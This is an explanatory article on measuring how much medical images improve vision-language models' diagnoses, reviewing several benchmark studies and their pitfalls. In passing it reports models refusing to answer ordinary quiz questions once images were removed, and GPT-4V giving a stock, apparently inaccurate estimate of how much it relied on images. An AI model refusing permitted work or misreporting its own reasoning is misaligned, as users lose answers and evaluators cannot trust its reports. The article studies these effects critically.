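# Whether AI models diagnose better with medical images, and how to compare them with and without the picture

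## What it means for a model to gain from an image

Vision-language models are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and some developers have trained versions further on medical material, as Google did with MedGemma. A doctor can give one of these models a patient's written history, either alone or with a picture such as a photograph of a rash, an X-ray, a slice of a CT scan or an image of a stained tissue slide. Researchers have tested whether adding the picture helps in general medicine, radiology, dermatology and pathology. Their results conflict, partly because "the image helped" can mean several things.

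A hypothetical 34-year-old woman sees her doctor about a red patch on her thigh. It has grown for a week, it hardly itches or hurts, and she has felt tired and slightly feverish since a walking holiday. From that history, a model might rank cellulitis (a bacterial skin infection) first, ahead of ringworm and the early rash of Lyme disease, which ticks spread. A photograph shows that the patch has a red centre, with paler skin around it and a red rim. Given the photograph as well, the model ranks Lyme disease first, which is the correct diagnosis.

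But if the history had mentioned a tick bite, the model would probably have named Lyme disease from the words alone, and the same photograph would have added nothing. If the patch had been evenly red, as Lyme rashes can be, the photograph might have pushed a model that already had the right answer back to cellulitis.

Both outcomes are possible because of the way a picture enters the model. A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text that it represents as long lists of numbers. To make it accept pictures, developers commonly add an image encoder and a learned connector, which converts the encoder's output into the same kind of lists the model uses for words (*LatentLens*, 2026). In Gemma 3, an open Google model, the encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 visual tokens, which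 go into the prompt with the words (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). MedGemma follows the same design, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). This description covers only open models, because OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4 encodes images (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025). The language model can use the visual tokens when it composes an answer, but the design doesn't force it to, and without them it still has a prompt and usually still gives a diagnosis.

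### Arms, answer formats and scores

The input conditions of an experiment are called arms, and the three that matter here are text only, image only, and text plus image. In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) ran all three on 945 picture-quiz cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4V Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced, got 48% right from the text, 37% from the image and 63% from both.

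Such figures mean little without the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing. The chance level is 20% for questions with five answer options, as in this quiz, and 10% for *CaseScope* (2026), a set of pathology cases with ten options each. If the number of options varies, the chance level is the average across all questions. For example, a test with 170 five-option questions and 15 four-option questions has a chance level of 20.4%.

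A list of options also carries information. If the options are Lyme disease, shingles, psoriasis, eczema and a burn, the woman's history is enough to pick Lyme disease. The wording of the options can help even without a history. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a guesser on the answer choices and some details about their form and source, without the question or the picture. On one medical dataset, it reached 57.78%, where chance was 20%. Open diagnosis, in which the model must name the disease itself, removes these clues. *AgentClinic*, a test built around simulated consultations, takes cases that human readers see with answer options and withholds the options from the model. But somebody must then judge whether the model's answer means the same thing as the official diagnosis.

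Models usually answer open questions with a ranked list of diagnoses, which is commonly scored in one of two ways. Top-1 scoring counts a case as right only if the correct diagnosis is first, while top-10 scoring counts it as right if the correct diagnosis is anywhere in the first ten. The choice can determine whether a model appears to gain from an image. In the invented case, the text-only list was cellulitis, ringworm, Lyme disease, which is wrong under top-1 and right under top-10. For the same pair of answers, adding the photograph therefore improves the score under top-1 but not under top-10.

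### Image gain and headroom

Write A for accuracy. The image gain G is the accuracy with text plus image minus the accuracy with the same text alone:

$$G = A(\text{text+image}) - A(\text{text})$$

A gain of 5 points is modest if the text-only arm gets half the cases wrong, and large if it gets only 6% wrong. Hence a second quantity, headroom: the share of cases still wrong with text alone, 1 − A(text), which is the most that the image could add. Dividing one by the other gives the share of headroom that the image closed:

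$$\frac{G}{1 - A(\text{text})}$$

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients twice, once from the history and once from the history with the photograph.

| | Right with text only | Wrong with text only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with text plus image | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Wrong with text plus image | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, so the gain is 10 points. The headroom was 35 points, and the image closed 10/35 of it, or about 29%. The 60 patients in the first cell contribute nothing to the gain, and neither do the 20 whom the model got wrong both times. All of it comes from the 15 cases that the image rescued and the 5 that it spoiled. From the figure of 10 alone nobody could tell that there were any spoiled cases. An image that rescued 10 patients and harmed none would give the same gain, and so would one that rescued 35 and spoiled 25, and a hospital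 would feel differently about those two. (Whether 15 against 5 could be luck is a matter for a significance test on the 20 cases where the arms disagree.)

*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing examinations, once with the images and once without, and its results can be sorted into the same four cells. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, was right both times on 53.2% of the questions, right only with the image on 26.6%, right only without it on 3.7%, and wrong both times on 16.6%. Its accuracy was therefore 22.9 points higher with the images, which is 53% of the headroom (the share of questions it got wrong without them).

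In one case, adding the image turned Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answer into a wrong one. A 25-day-old girl was vomiting after feeds but gaining weight and passing stools every day. Without the contrast X-ray, the model inferred harmless reflux from this history and correctly chose to lay her on her right side. With the X-ray, it reported a corkscrew shape in the bowel, diagnosed a twisted gut and chose emergency surgery.

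Measuring gains as a share of headroom also changes how the examinations compare. For the commercial models that Xun and colleagues tested, images raised scores by an average of 5.7 points on the physicians' questions and 39.8 points on the public health nurses' questions, a sevenfold difference. But from the text alone, the models answered 81.8% of the physicians' questions correctly and only 32.4% of the nurses'. As shares of headroom, the gains are about 31% and 59%, less than a twofold difference. The types of image differ too. Nearly all of those in the nurses' examination are charts and tables, whose contents are seldom repeated in the question text.

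How one marks a refusal matters as well. Once the images were gone, GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of the questions. Counting every refusal as an error gives the gain of 22.9 points; leaving those questions out gives 17.0; crediting them with the accuracy that GPT-5 reached when told to guess gives 20.1. (Telling the model that the picture is missing and asking for a guess is guess mode, and removing the picture without a word is mirage mode.)

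### What has to stay the same between the arms

The formula requires the same cases and the same text in both arms. Comparing different cases can even reverse the sign of the result. GPT-5 averaged 95.1% on the Japanese questions that never had an image and 78.8% on those that did, but on the illustrated questions it did far better with the pictures than without. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, has a subtler version of this problem. GPT-6-Astra passed 23.4% of consultations in the multimodal setting and 22.4% in the text-only one. The multimodal figure covers 579 cases and the text-only figure 540, because 39 cases make no sense without the visual evidence, and many of the rest contain no image in either setting. The one-point difference is therefore a poor measure of what an image adds in the cases that have one.

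A leaked finding is something visible in the image that the accompanying text already states. If the woman's history includes "a ring-shaped rash with a pale band", the text-only arm will diagnose her correctly and the gain disappears. *What are you looking at?* reports an extreme example, in which models trained to classify chest X-rays had an area under the ROC curve of 0.941 from the clinical report alone, 0.629 from the X-ray alone and 0.966 from both. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A leak is not always a design mistake, because doctors do describe rashes in their notes. Somebody may want to know what a photograph adds to a good description, though that is a different question from what it adds to the patient's own story.

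Text can also reveal the diagnosis without describing anything visible. One quiz case that Buckley and colleagues used concerns a rash under ultraviolet light. Without the photograph, GPT-4V Turbo named erythrasma, a bacterial skin infection, reasoning that this is the condition ultraviolet light is used to identify.

The other threat is contamination, which means that the test cases or their answers were in the model's training data. It can make the gain from the image look too small or too large. If the model has memorised the wording of a published case, it will be right with or without the image, and the image will seem useless. If the image triggers the remembered answer, the gain will include a diagnosis that the model recalled rather than worked out. Buckley and colleagues applied the usual check, which is to compare the model's results on cases published before and after its training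 data end.

### Raising accuracy, using the image and reading the image

Image gain shows whether the picture raises accuracy. Two further questions are whether the model uses the image at all and whether it can read the image on its own. The answers to these three questions can differ, but people often take image gain, or just a high score with the picture attached, as evidence on the other two.

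A model can score above 50% on yes-or-no questions about X-rays without using the images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems such questions about chest X-rays. LLaVA-Med-7B, a small medical model, answered Yes every time. It scored 59.7% on the questions about whether a named finding was present, because the finding was present in about 60% of them. To test whether the systems used the image, the researchers kept the question and swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the right answer was the opposite. LLaVA-Med-7B changed none of its correct answers, while four other systems changed about half of theirs.

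An image can also clearly affect a model's answers and make them less accurate. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) tested models on newborn jaundice with a photograph of the baby, with the blood level of bilirubin (the pigment that turns the skin yellow), and with both. A threshold of 12.9 mg/dL separated the two groups of babies perfectly, and one model, Qwen2.5, scored almost 100% from the number alone, so the photograph could hardly have improved its accuracy. Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 all did worse with the photograph and the number than with the number alone. All three did better with both than with the photograph alone, which could be mistaken for a benefit of combining images with text, but that gain came from the text.

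A model's answers can also change when images are added without the model having used them. With images, Hulu-Med 4B, another small medical model in the Japanese experiment, went from wrong to right on 8.3% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.0%, a net gain of 0.3 points. It may have read the images and been helped about as often as it was misled, or it may have ignored them and changed its answers for other reasons. To find out which, Xun and colleagues looked at questions whose answer options are themselves images, so that nobody can choose sensibly without seeing them. The medical models averaged 19.8% on these, against a chance level of 20.4%, and the researchers concluded that the models were not reading the images. That may go slightly too far, because many of these questions come from the pharmacists' examination, where the options are often chemical structures, and a model could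 fail on those and still get something from a photograph of a rash. Still, the result makes it more likely that Hulu-Med's answers changed for reasons other than what the images showed.

Comparing a model's score on images alone with chance shows whether it can read an image without text. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 scored 67% and Gemini 3 Pro 68% from images alone, where chance was 50%, so both could read the images to some degree. When text accompanied the image, however, the models' answers depended mostly on the text. Replacing the image while keeping the text lowered most models' scores only slightly, while conflicting text drove every model below chance, to between 17% and 34%.

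A model's image encoder may read an image better than the full model does. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compares MedGemma with its image encoder, MedSigLIP, on four sets of skin images. Because MedSigLIP was trained to match pictures with texts, it can work alone by picking the disease name that best matches the photograph. With the same list of names and no extra training, it beat MedGemma on all four sets, by an average of 10.26 points. On one set, Derm7pt, MedSigLIP scored 24.18% and MedGemma scored 16.46%. Some of what the encoder extracts from a skin photograph is evidently lost before MedGemma gives its answer, so a model may gain nothing from an image even when its encoder has picked up the disease.

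## The New England Journal of Medicine's image quiz and long case records

Every week the *New England Journal of Medicine* posts an Image Challenge, a medical picture with a question and five possible answers. The picture might show a rash, an eye, a chest X-ray or a stained tissue sample. Tens of thousands of people, presumably mostly doctors and medical students, answer each one on the journal's website and app, and the journal publishes how many chose each option. The quiz is useful for measuring image gain because the amount of text varies widely between questions. Several hundred questions read only "What is the diagnosis?", while others are up to 128 words long and give the patient's history, test results and sometimes a description of the picture.

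Buckley and colleagues began testing models on the quiz in October 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4V. Their first preprint covered 934 quiz cases. A 2024 revision tested GPT-4V Turbo on 945 cases, and *Nature Communications* published a version with eight models and 1,090 cases in June 2026. On the 945 cases, human respondents averaged 49%, while GPT-4V Turbo scored 48% with the text alone and 63% with the text and image. Its 15-point gain was 29% of the 52 points it could have gained.

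### Short texts, long texts and refusals

That average mixes cases in which only the image helped with cases in which it didn't help at all. In the first preprint, Buckley and colleagues split the cases into ten groups by the number of words in the question. Where the text was shortest, GPT-4V did no better with text and image than with the image alone, as one would expect with only four words of text. It beat random guessing but not the human respondents. Where the text was longest, it did no better with both than with the text alone, and it scored far above the humans with or without the image. Only the groups in between showed better results with both than with either alone. The humans scored about the same however long the text was, so they were probably relying mostly on the image.

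The shortest questions also show a large benefit under the formula for image gain, because a model without the image receives only "What is the diagnosis?" and five options, and can hardly do well. But few doctors diagnose from a photograph alone. The middle groups are closer to a clinic, where a doctor has some history and examines the patient to reach a diagnosis.

Word count is a rough measure, though, because some of the longer texts contain leaked findings. A gain of zero in the longest group may therefore not mean that the history alone was enough.

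In one case from 2007, a recent immigrant from Pakistan had skin lesions that neither itched nor felt numb. From the photograph alone, GPT-4V chose scrofula, a form of tuberculosis that affects the lymph nodes of the neck. From the text alone, it chose leprosy, on the grounds that it is more common in parts of Pakistan, and it chose leprosy again when given both. Leprosy was correct, but only 25% of the human respondents picked it. In another case, the text was just the four-word question and the photograph showed a sunken breastbone. GPT-4V chose the opposite deformity, a protruding breastbone, although 79% of the humans got it right. Without the photograph, it declined to answer.

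Some answers changed even though GPT-4V received no new information about the patient. From the image alone, an abdominal X-ray dotted with dense specks, its diagnosis was chronic laxative use. Adding the question, which revealed only that the image was an abdominal X-ray, changed the answer to a swallowed heavy metal, which was correct. Adding an instruction to think step by step changed it back to laxative use. So some of the cases where an extra input seems to make an answer right or wrong are probably just variation between runs.

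Buckley and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, which pushed text-only accuracy below chance in the groups with the shortest texts. This also makes the gain from the image look bigger, as it did for GPT-5 on the Japanese questions, but possibly by much more here. If GPT-4V Turbo had declined to answer 300 of the 945 questions without the image (the true number may be quite different), random guesses on those would have raised its text-only score from 48% to about 54% and cut the gain from 15 points to 9.

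### Newer models and the choice of cases

Later models scored higher, but how much the image appears to add depends heavily on which quiz cases researchers chose. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 743 quiz questions, many with hardly any text. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions from August 2021 to May 2025, all with a patient history. Both studies included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding the image raised its score by 14.9 points in the first study and 1.5 in the second.

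The table sets their results beside GPT-4V Turbo's. All figures are percentages, except the number of cases and the gain in points.

| Model | Quiz cases | Text only | Text plus image | Image gain | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V Turbo | 945 | 48 | 63 | 15 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 743 | 67.6 | 80.9 | 13.3 | 41 |
| o3 | 743 | 67.0 | 80.9 | 13.9 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 743 | 65.0 | 79.9 | 14.9 | 43 |
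| o4-mini | 743 | 66.5 | 75.9 | 9.4 | 28 |
| o4-mini-high | 200 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 200 | 89.0 | 92.0 | 3.0 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Qwen 3 | 200 | 77.0 | 69.0 | −8.0 | none |

Differences in Gemini's text-only scores explain most of the disagreement about it. When every question included a history, Gemini got 90% right without the pictures, so adding them could raise its score by at most 10 points. On the mixed set, it got 65% right without pictures, leaving room for a gain of up to 35 points.

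Gu and colleagues also picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. On these, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, a gain of nearly 29 points. If all 175 belong to the set of 743, they make up less than a quarter of the questions but account for 50 of the 99 extra correct answers GPT-5 gave with images. The gain on the other 568 questions would then be under 9 points.

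A text-only score of 37.7% is still suspiciously high for questions that supposedly can't be answered from text. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, GPT-5's text-only score fell to 20.0%, the level of chance. The original options had evidently helped it, either because it could infer which diagnosis a quiz-setter would choose or because it had memorized the question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without the images because it usually declined to answer. On the full set, images raised its score by 29.6 points, more than twice GPT-5's gain, and refusals account for at least part of that difference.

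### What a score near the ceiling can show

The best performer in the test by Zhou and colleagues was o4-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini set to reason at greater length. It got 188 of the 200 cases right with text and image and 185 with text alone. This gain of 1.5 points is a tenth of the older GPT-4V Turbo's, but text alone left only 7.5 points to gain. The image closed 20% of that headroom, compared with 29% for GPT-4V Turbo. These shares don't support the conclusion that newer models have almost stopped using pictures, which the gains alone might suggest.

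These results also give little support for any other conclusion, because the 20% figure rests on a net difference of three cases. One case more or less would make it 27% or 13%. Even if the images corrected three wrong diagnoses and caused no new errors, a paired test would give p = 0.25.

The near-ceiling scores show that a good model of 2025, given a history and five options, could answer about nine in ten of these questions without the picture. Too few of the 200 cases required the picture to test whether the model could read it. The scores also don't show that images are useless in a clinic. Patients don't arrive with five options, and unlike a quiz writer, the person writing down their history doesn't yet know the diagnosis.

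Some of the remaining errors also had little to do with vision. Of the 12 cases that o4-mini-high got wrong when given both the picture and the text, Zhou and colleagues attributed ten to faulty diagnostic reasoning, such as giving too much weight to a minor finding, and only two to misreading the picture or the text or failing to connect them. The model got 6 of the 12 right when told to reason in five labelled steps, and 7 right when given three solved examples instead. But they tried the new prompts only on the failures, so the score could only rise, and it is unknown how many of the 188 correct answers the same prompts would have made wrong.

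Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 16 fewer cases right with the pictures than without them, a drop of 8 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may have hallucinated visual findings that conflicted with a case history that was sufficient by itself. But the open-weight model they name, Qwen3-235B-A22B, accepts only text, so Alibaba's chat service must have handled the pictures in some other way, perhaps by passing the question to a different model. If so, the comparison was between two different models, and the drop doesn't measure how images affected either one.

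### A score of 91.5% from the picture alone

The oddest result in this test is that o4-mini-high got 183 of the 200 cases (91.5%) right from the images alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65%, Claude 4 Opus 54% and Qwen 3 36.5%. The prompt that Zhou and colleagues published for the image-only test lists only the images as input. If they left out the answer options as well as the history, o4-mini-high named the right disease about nine times out of ten with nothing but the images to go on.

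Skill at reading images is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 175 picture-dependent questions that Gu and colleagues selected come close to an image-only test because their text adds so little. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4% on them with the picture, close to its 65% from images alone. On the same questions, o4-mini scored 58.9%, nearly 33 points below o4-mini-high's score from images alone. The cases differ, and longer reasoning might help somewhat, but a gain that large would be surprising.

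Zhou and colleagues raise the possibility that o4-mini had memorised the cases. OpenAI gives June 1, 2024 as the end of the model's knowledge, and the 200 cases fill 200 consecutive weeks, so about 52 of them appeared after that date. The model got 17 of the 200 wrong. Even if all 17 errors were among the 52 newer cases, it got 35 of those (67%) right without having seen them in training. In that scenario, it would also have needed a perfect score on the 148 older cases.

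That leaves the possibility that the model looked the answers up. Zhou and colleagues entered their questions on the companies' chat websites, and o4-mini-high could search the web while answering in ChatGPT. They don't mention switching search off in their methods section. The quiz and the journal's explanations are online, and a good description of an unusual picture might be enough to find them. The model's results by difficulty would fit this too, since a case that doctors find hard is no harder to look up. With text and image, o4-mini-high got 98.5% of the easy cases and 92.4% of the difficult ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.0% to 81.8%.

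This evidence is circumstantial, and rerunning the test without search would settle the question. But if the model did search, the text-only results are affected too, since a written history is even easier to search for than a picture. The ceiling in this test would then be partly a result of search, and the choice of cases would explain less of the gap between Gemini's two results than it appears to in the table.

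### Cases published after the training data end

GPT-4V's training data ended in 2022, so it can't have memorised the quiz cases from 2023. In the first preprint by Buckley and colleagues, GPT-4V was given both text and image, and scored 60% on the 893 cases from 2005 to 2022 and 76% on the 41 cases from 2023. The 2023 score is imprecise (95% confidence interval 60% to 88%), but there is no sign of the drop expected if GPT-4V had memorised the older cases. Human respondents scored 49% on the older cases and 51% on the newer ones.

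This is less reassuring than it looks, because the quiz had changed. Every weekly case from August 2021 onwards came with a history, so the hundreds of four-word questions must be older. GPT-4V did much better with more text, so the 2023 cases should have been easier for it, and that advantage could have hidden a real drop in its score from not having memorized the answers. The steady human score doesn't rule this out, since the humans did equally well with short and long texts. A fairer comparison would match old and new cases by the length of their text.

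Memorisation also matters here mainly because it affects the image gain. Measuring that effect requires both the text-only and text-plus-image scores on each side of the cutoff, since it can't be detected from the text-plus-image scores alone.

In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues used 272 cases from June 2009 to March 2025, but they didn't separate old cases from new, and they acknowledge that they can't exclude contamination. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) has a more careful design, which sorts the journal's cases by each model's own cutoff month. It collects 20 answers per case, because a single answer may be a fluke, and tests whether the correct diagnosis appears more often in the lists of diagnoses for older cases. It does this for the model alone, after helpful context from an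 expert, and after misleading context. The cases before and after the cutoff are still different cases, so differences between them could hide memorisation or be mistaken for it.

### When the text points the wrong way

Sheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and ByteDance's Doubao the image alone and then the image with the text. Claude 3.7 rose from 47.1% to 89.0%, GPT-4o from 58.8% to 88.6% and Doubao from 42.6% to 71.0%. These are gains from adding text. The experiment had no text-only arm, so the headline finding that multimodal testing beats image-only testing is no evidence that the images helped. (One chart also draws the line for chance at 50%, although the quiz has five options. Claude 3.7's image-only score would fall below that line, but it is more than twice the true chance level.)

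The case-by-case results are more useful because they include the cases where adding the text turned a right answer wrong. Adding the text corrected 120 of Claude 3.7's answers and made 6 wrong. For GPT-4o, it corrected 89 and made 8 wrong, and for Doubao, it corrected 77 and made none wrong.

In a case from October 2021, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 both correctly diagnosed nocardiosis, a rare bacterial infection, from a brain scan with several ring-shaped lesions and a microscope picture of branching, thread-like bacteria. Both switched to listeriosis when given text that said the patient was elderly and had a weakened immune system. The text also mentioned rod-shaped bacteria of a broad class that includes the causes of both infections. In another case, a model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever because of a tick bite and fever in the text, when the dark scab and swollen lymph nodes pointed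 to tularaemia. Sheng and colleagues inferred these explanations from the models' answers, and they describe the exercise as subjective.

GPT-4o lost 8 of the 160 diagnoses it had got right from the picture alone, and Claude 3.7 lost 6 of 128, only about 5% each. Text written to mislead does far more harm. In the 2026 version of their paper, Buckley and colleagues reported that it cut the accuracy of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, from 84% to 28%, not far above chance. They had already reported in the 2024 version that even mild suggestions of a wrong diagnosis could mislead a model in cases it had been able to answer from the image alone.

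Some deference to the text is reasonable. If the woman with the red patch on her thigh had mentioned that her son had ringworm, a doctor would rightly consider ringworm more seriously. But the doctor would still look at the patch, and a clear enough picture should outweigh a hint. The 56-point fall suggests that the picture often didn't outweigh the hint for o3. It also shows that a lack of room for improvement can't be the only reason for a small image gain on ordinary quiz cases, because misleading text left plenty of room and the picture still helped little.

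In 40 quiz cases, Gu and colleagues kept the question and options but swapped the picture for one that fitted a different option, which became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-5's score with the new pictures was still well above chance, so it was using the image. Its failures are harder to interpret. It may have remembered the original answer or been swayed by the text, or, as Gu and colleagues concede, the new pictures may have been harder to read.

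### Sixty-nine long case records

The journal also publishes long case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, known as clinicopathological conferences. Each one describes a difficult case in detail, with scans and other pictures, and an expert reasons towards a diagnosis before the journal reveals the final one. If pictures add little to the longest quiz texts, they should add even less to these records.

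Buckley and colleagues collected 80 case records from 2021 and 2022. They dropped four that weren't diagnostic puzzles, six that were too long for one prompt and one that GPT-4V refused to process, which left 69. The model received each case presentation up to the start of the expert's discussion and had to list possible diagnoses, with no answer options to choose from. One physician graded all the lists.

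With the text alone, GPT-4V's list included the correct diagnosis in 55 of the 69 cases (80%). With the text and the images, it did so in 40 (58%), and the physician's average mark for the quality of the lists fell from 4.7 to 4.2 out of 5. The model's main answer was correct in 22 cases without the images and 21 with them, so the images mainly worsened the rest of the list.

With images, GPT-4V tended to offer broad categories such as "inflammatory conditions" or "metastatic cancer", while its text-only lists named specific diseases. Buckley and colleagues think the pictures may have repeated information already in the case text and so diluted the important details. GPT-4V may instead have written vaguer answers whenever a prompt contained pictures, whatever they showed. Attaching irrelevant pictures to the same texts would have distinguished between these explanations.

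The 2024 version repeated the test with GPT-4V Turbo, giving the model the text alone, the text with the images, the text with the captions and tables, or everything together. Comparing the last two conditions measured the effect of adding images when the model already had the captions. The images either lowered performance or made no difference.

Lack of room for improvement can't fully explain these results. Without the images, the original GPT-4V left the correct diagnosis off its list in only 14 of the 69 cases, so there were few for the images to correct. But it failed to give the correct diagnosis as its main answer in 47 cases without the images and 48 with them.

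## Published case reports with records, pictures and captions

Doctors write case reports about patients whose disease was rare, unusual or hard to recognise. A report usually contains the patient's history, test results and several pictures with captions, so researchers can give a model any combination of these parts. The drawback is that the writer had seen the pictures and knew the diagnosis, and often describes in the text what the pictures show.

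### GPT-4 with and without vision

Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-4’s Diagnostic Accuracy*, used 363 reports from the *American Journal of Case Reports*. They cut each text off before the final diagnosis, deleted sentences that directly assessed the diagnosis, and asked the models for the ten most likely diseases. Text-only GPT-4 listed the right one in 319 cases (87.9%). GPT-4V, which also received the figures and tables, listed it in 309 (85.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first in 203 cases (55.9%) and GPT-4V in 161 (44.4%), a difference too large to attribute to chance.

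One of the patients had secondary syphilis. GPT-4, given only the text, ranked syphilis first. GPT-4V, which was also given laboratory tables and X-rays, listed almost only joint and bone diseases and left out syphilis. The X-rays seem to have shifted its diagnoses toward the joints.

The pictures may have caused the drop, but the two lists came from different systems. GPT-4 answered in June 2023, and GPT-4V answered in October and November. GPT-4V also had to estimate what percentage of its list rested on the text and what percentage on the files. The pictures, the change of model or the longer prompt could each have caused the loss of those 42 top diagnoses. Hirosawa and colleagues didn't run GPT-4V on the same prompt without the files, which would have held the model fixed. Buckley and colleagues held the model fixed on the long case records, and the images made almost no difference to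 how often GPT-4V's main answer was right. That makes it less likely that the pictures alone explain the drop here, although those records were few and the cases were different.

The experiment also put the pictures at a disadvantage. Hirosawa and colleagues merged all the figures and tables from a report into a single file at 96 dots per inch, and halved its size if it was too big to upload. The text already included the results of investigations. Even if they had used one model throughout, the experiment would have measured what a small picture adds to a text that already gives many of the picture's findings.

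GPT-4V's own estimates of how much the images contributed don't help much. In 190 of the 363 cases, it attributed exactly 30% of its list to the images. Hirosawa and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied mainly on text, though they acknowledge that the figure may not reflect how the model works. The same round number in more than half the cases looks like a stock answer. They also found that GPT-4V did better on cases with MRI scans, and suggest that such scans direct it to the right organ. But they don't report the same analysis for text-only GPT-4, which may also have done better on those cases.

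### What a caption can separate

A picture helps only if the model reads it correctly and reasons correctly from it. Researchers can test these steps separately by adding a caption arm, in which the model gets a written description instead of the picture. If the model does well with the description but badly with the picture, it probably misread the picture. If it does badly with both, it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to use what the picture shows.

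Mikhail, Milad and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Performance of GPT-4 in Complex Ophthalmology Cases*, tested GPT-4 on 422 eye cases from *JAMA Ophthalmology*. GPT-4 named the right disease in 47.9% of cases in the condition they call text only, which included written descriptions of the figures. It did so in 38.4% when the figures replaced those descriptions, and in 49.3% when it had both. The drop of almost ten points therefore doesn't show the effect of adding figures, because the descriptions were removed at the same time.

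The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 got less from the pictures than from somebody else's account of them. It can't show what the pictures add to the history, because no arm had the history alone. GPT-4 might have scored 20% that way, or 38%. Once it had the descriptions, adding the pictures raised its score by only 1.4 points, well within chance. (The confidence interval that Mikhail and colleagues give for the 49.3%, from 48.54% to 50.08%, is far too narrow for 422 cases. About 45% to 54% would be right.)

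Of the 43 tumour and pathology cases, GPT-4 diagnosed 31 correctly from the descriptions alone, 18 from the figures alone and 21 from both. If it had ignored the figures, it should have done about as well with both as with the descriptions alone, so the figures may have made its diagnoses worse. But the descriptions-only results came from the team's earlier study, and OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies.

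Like a history, a caption can reveal the diagnosis. Its writer usually knows the diagnosis, picks out the important detail and describes it in textbook language. For the woman with the red patch on her thigh, a caption might say "bull's-eye rash", a phrase strongly associated with Lyme disease. The photograph shows the same pattern, but also hair, shadows and uneven skin, and the model has to work out which of these matters. The difference between a model's results with captions and with pictures therefore reflects the expert's judgement as well as the model's failure to see. Having someone who doesn't know the diagnosis write the captions would reduce the problem, as would removing the findings from them.

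### Seven combinations of record, image and caption

*MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 625 cases from journals and case websites, averaging 833 words and 2.79 images each. Models must list ten possible diagnoses without being given options. GPT-5 rewrote each caption to keep only details such as the type of examination, body part, angle, stain and magnification. Medical students then checked for leaks, and two senior physicians removed cases in which the material didn't support the diagnosis.

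The researchers tested seven inputs:

- the record alone
- the images alone
- the record with captions
- the images with captions
- the record with images
- the record with images and their own captions
- the record with images and captions from other patients

The full input, with each image's own caption, consistently did best, and removing any part of it lowered the score. The gain from images can be measured by comparing the record with images against the record alone, or the full input against the record with captions. The second comparison is safer because any clues in the captions are present in both arms. Images still improved the score in that comparison, even though the model already had a long record and knew which examinations the doctors had done. These results, from newer models and a different set of cases, are more favorable to images than GPT-4V's results on the long case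 records.

The stripped captions still contained clues. Wei and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep measurements and classifications, including "Stage III" and "Ki-67=30%". Ki-67 is a protein that marks dividing cells and is commonly measured in tumours. A model that reads either phrase can guess that the patient has cancer without looking at the slide.

With captions from other patients, the models did worse than with no captions. Wei and colleagues conclude that models rely on captions as a bridge to the images. The result does show that captions affect the models' answers, but a simpler explanation for the drop is that the wrong captions add false information about the patient. A photograph of a rash with the caption of a liver biopsy could mislead a doctor too. Adding the wrong captions to the record without any images would show how much of the harm comes from the false information alone.

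The scoring method also affects the results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included the main diagnosis among its ten answers for 68.0% of cases when Wei and colleagues matched diagnoses by their codes in the World Health Organization's disease classification. When they matched the same answers by similarity of wording, it scored 56.5%. That 11.5-point difference is as large as many of the gains researchers report from adding images, so answers given with and without images need to be scored the same way.

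Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to describe 100 of the images, and had GPT-5 grade the descriptions against the original captions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 79.8 out of 100, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81.9. But its first five diagnoses included the main one in only 41.4% of cases, compared with 65.9% for Gemini. It also did poorly on a test of knowledge about 90 diseases. Evidently a model can describe images almost as well as the best one but lack the medical knowledge to interpret the findings.

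### Expert findings in place of the pictures

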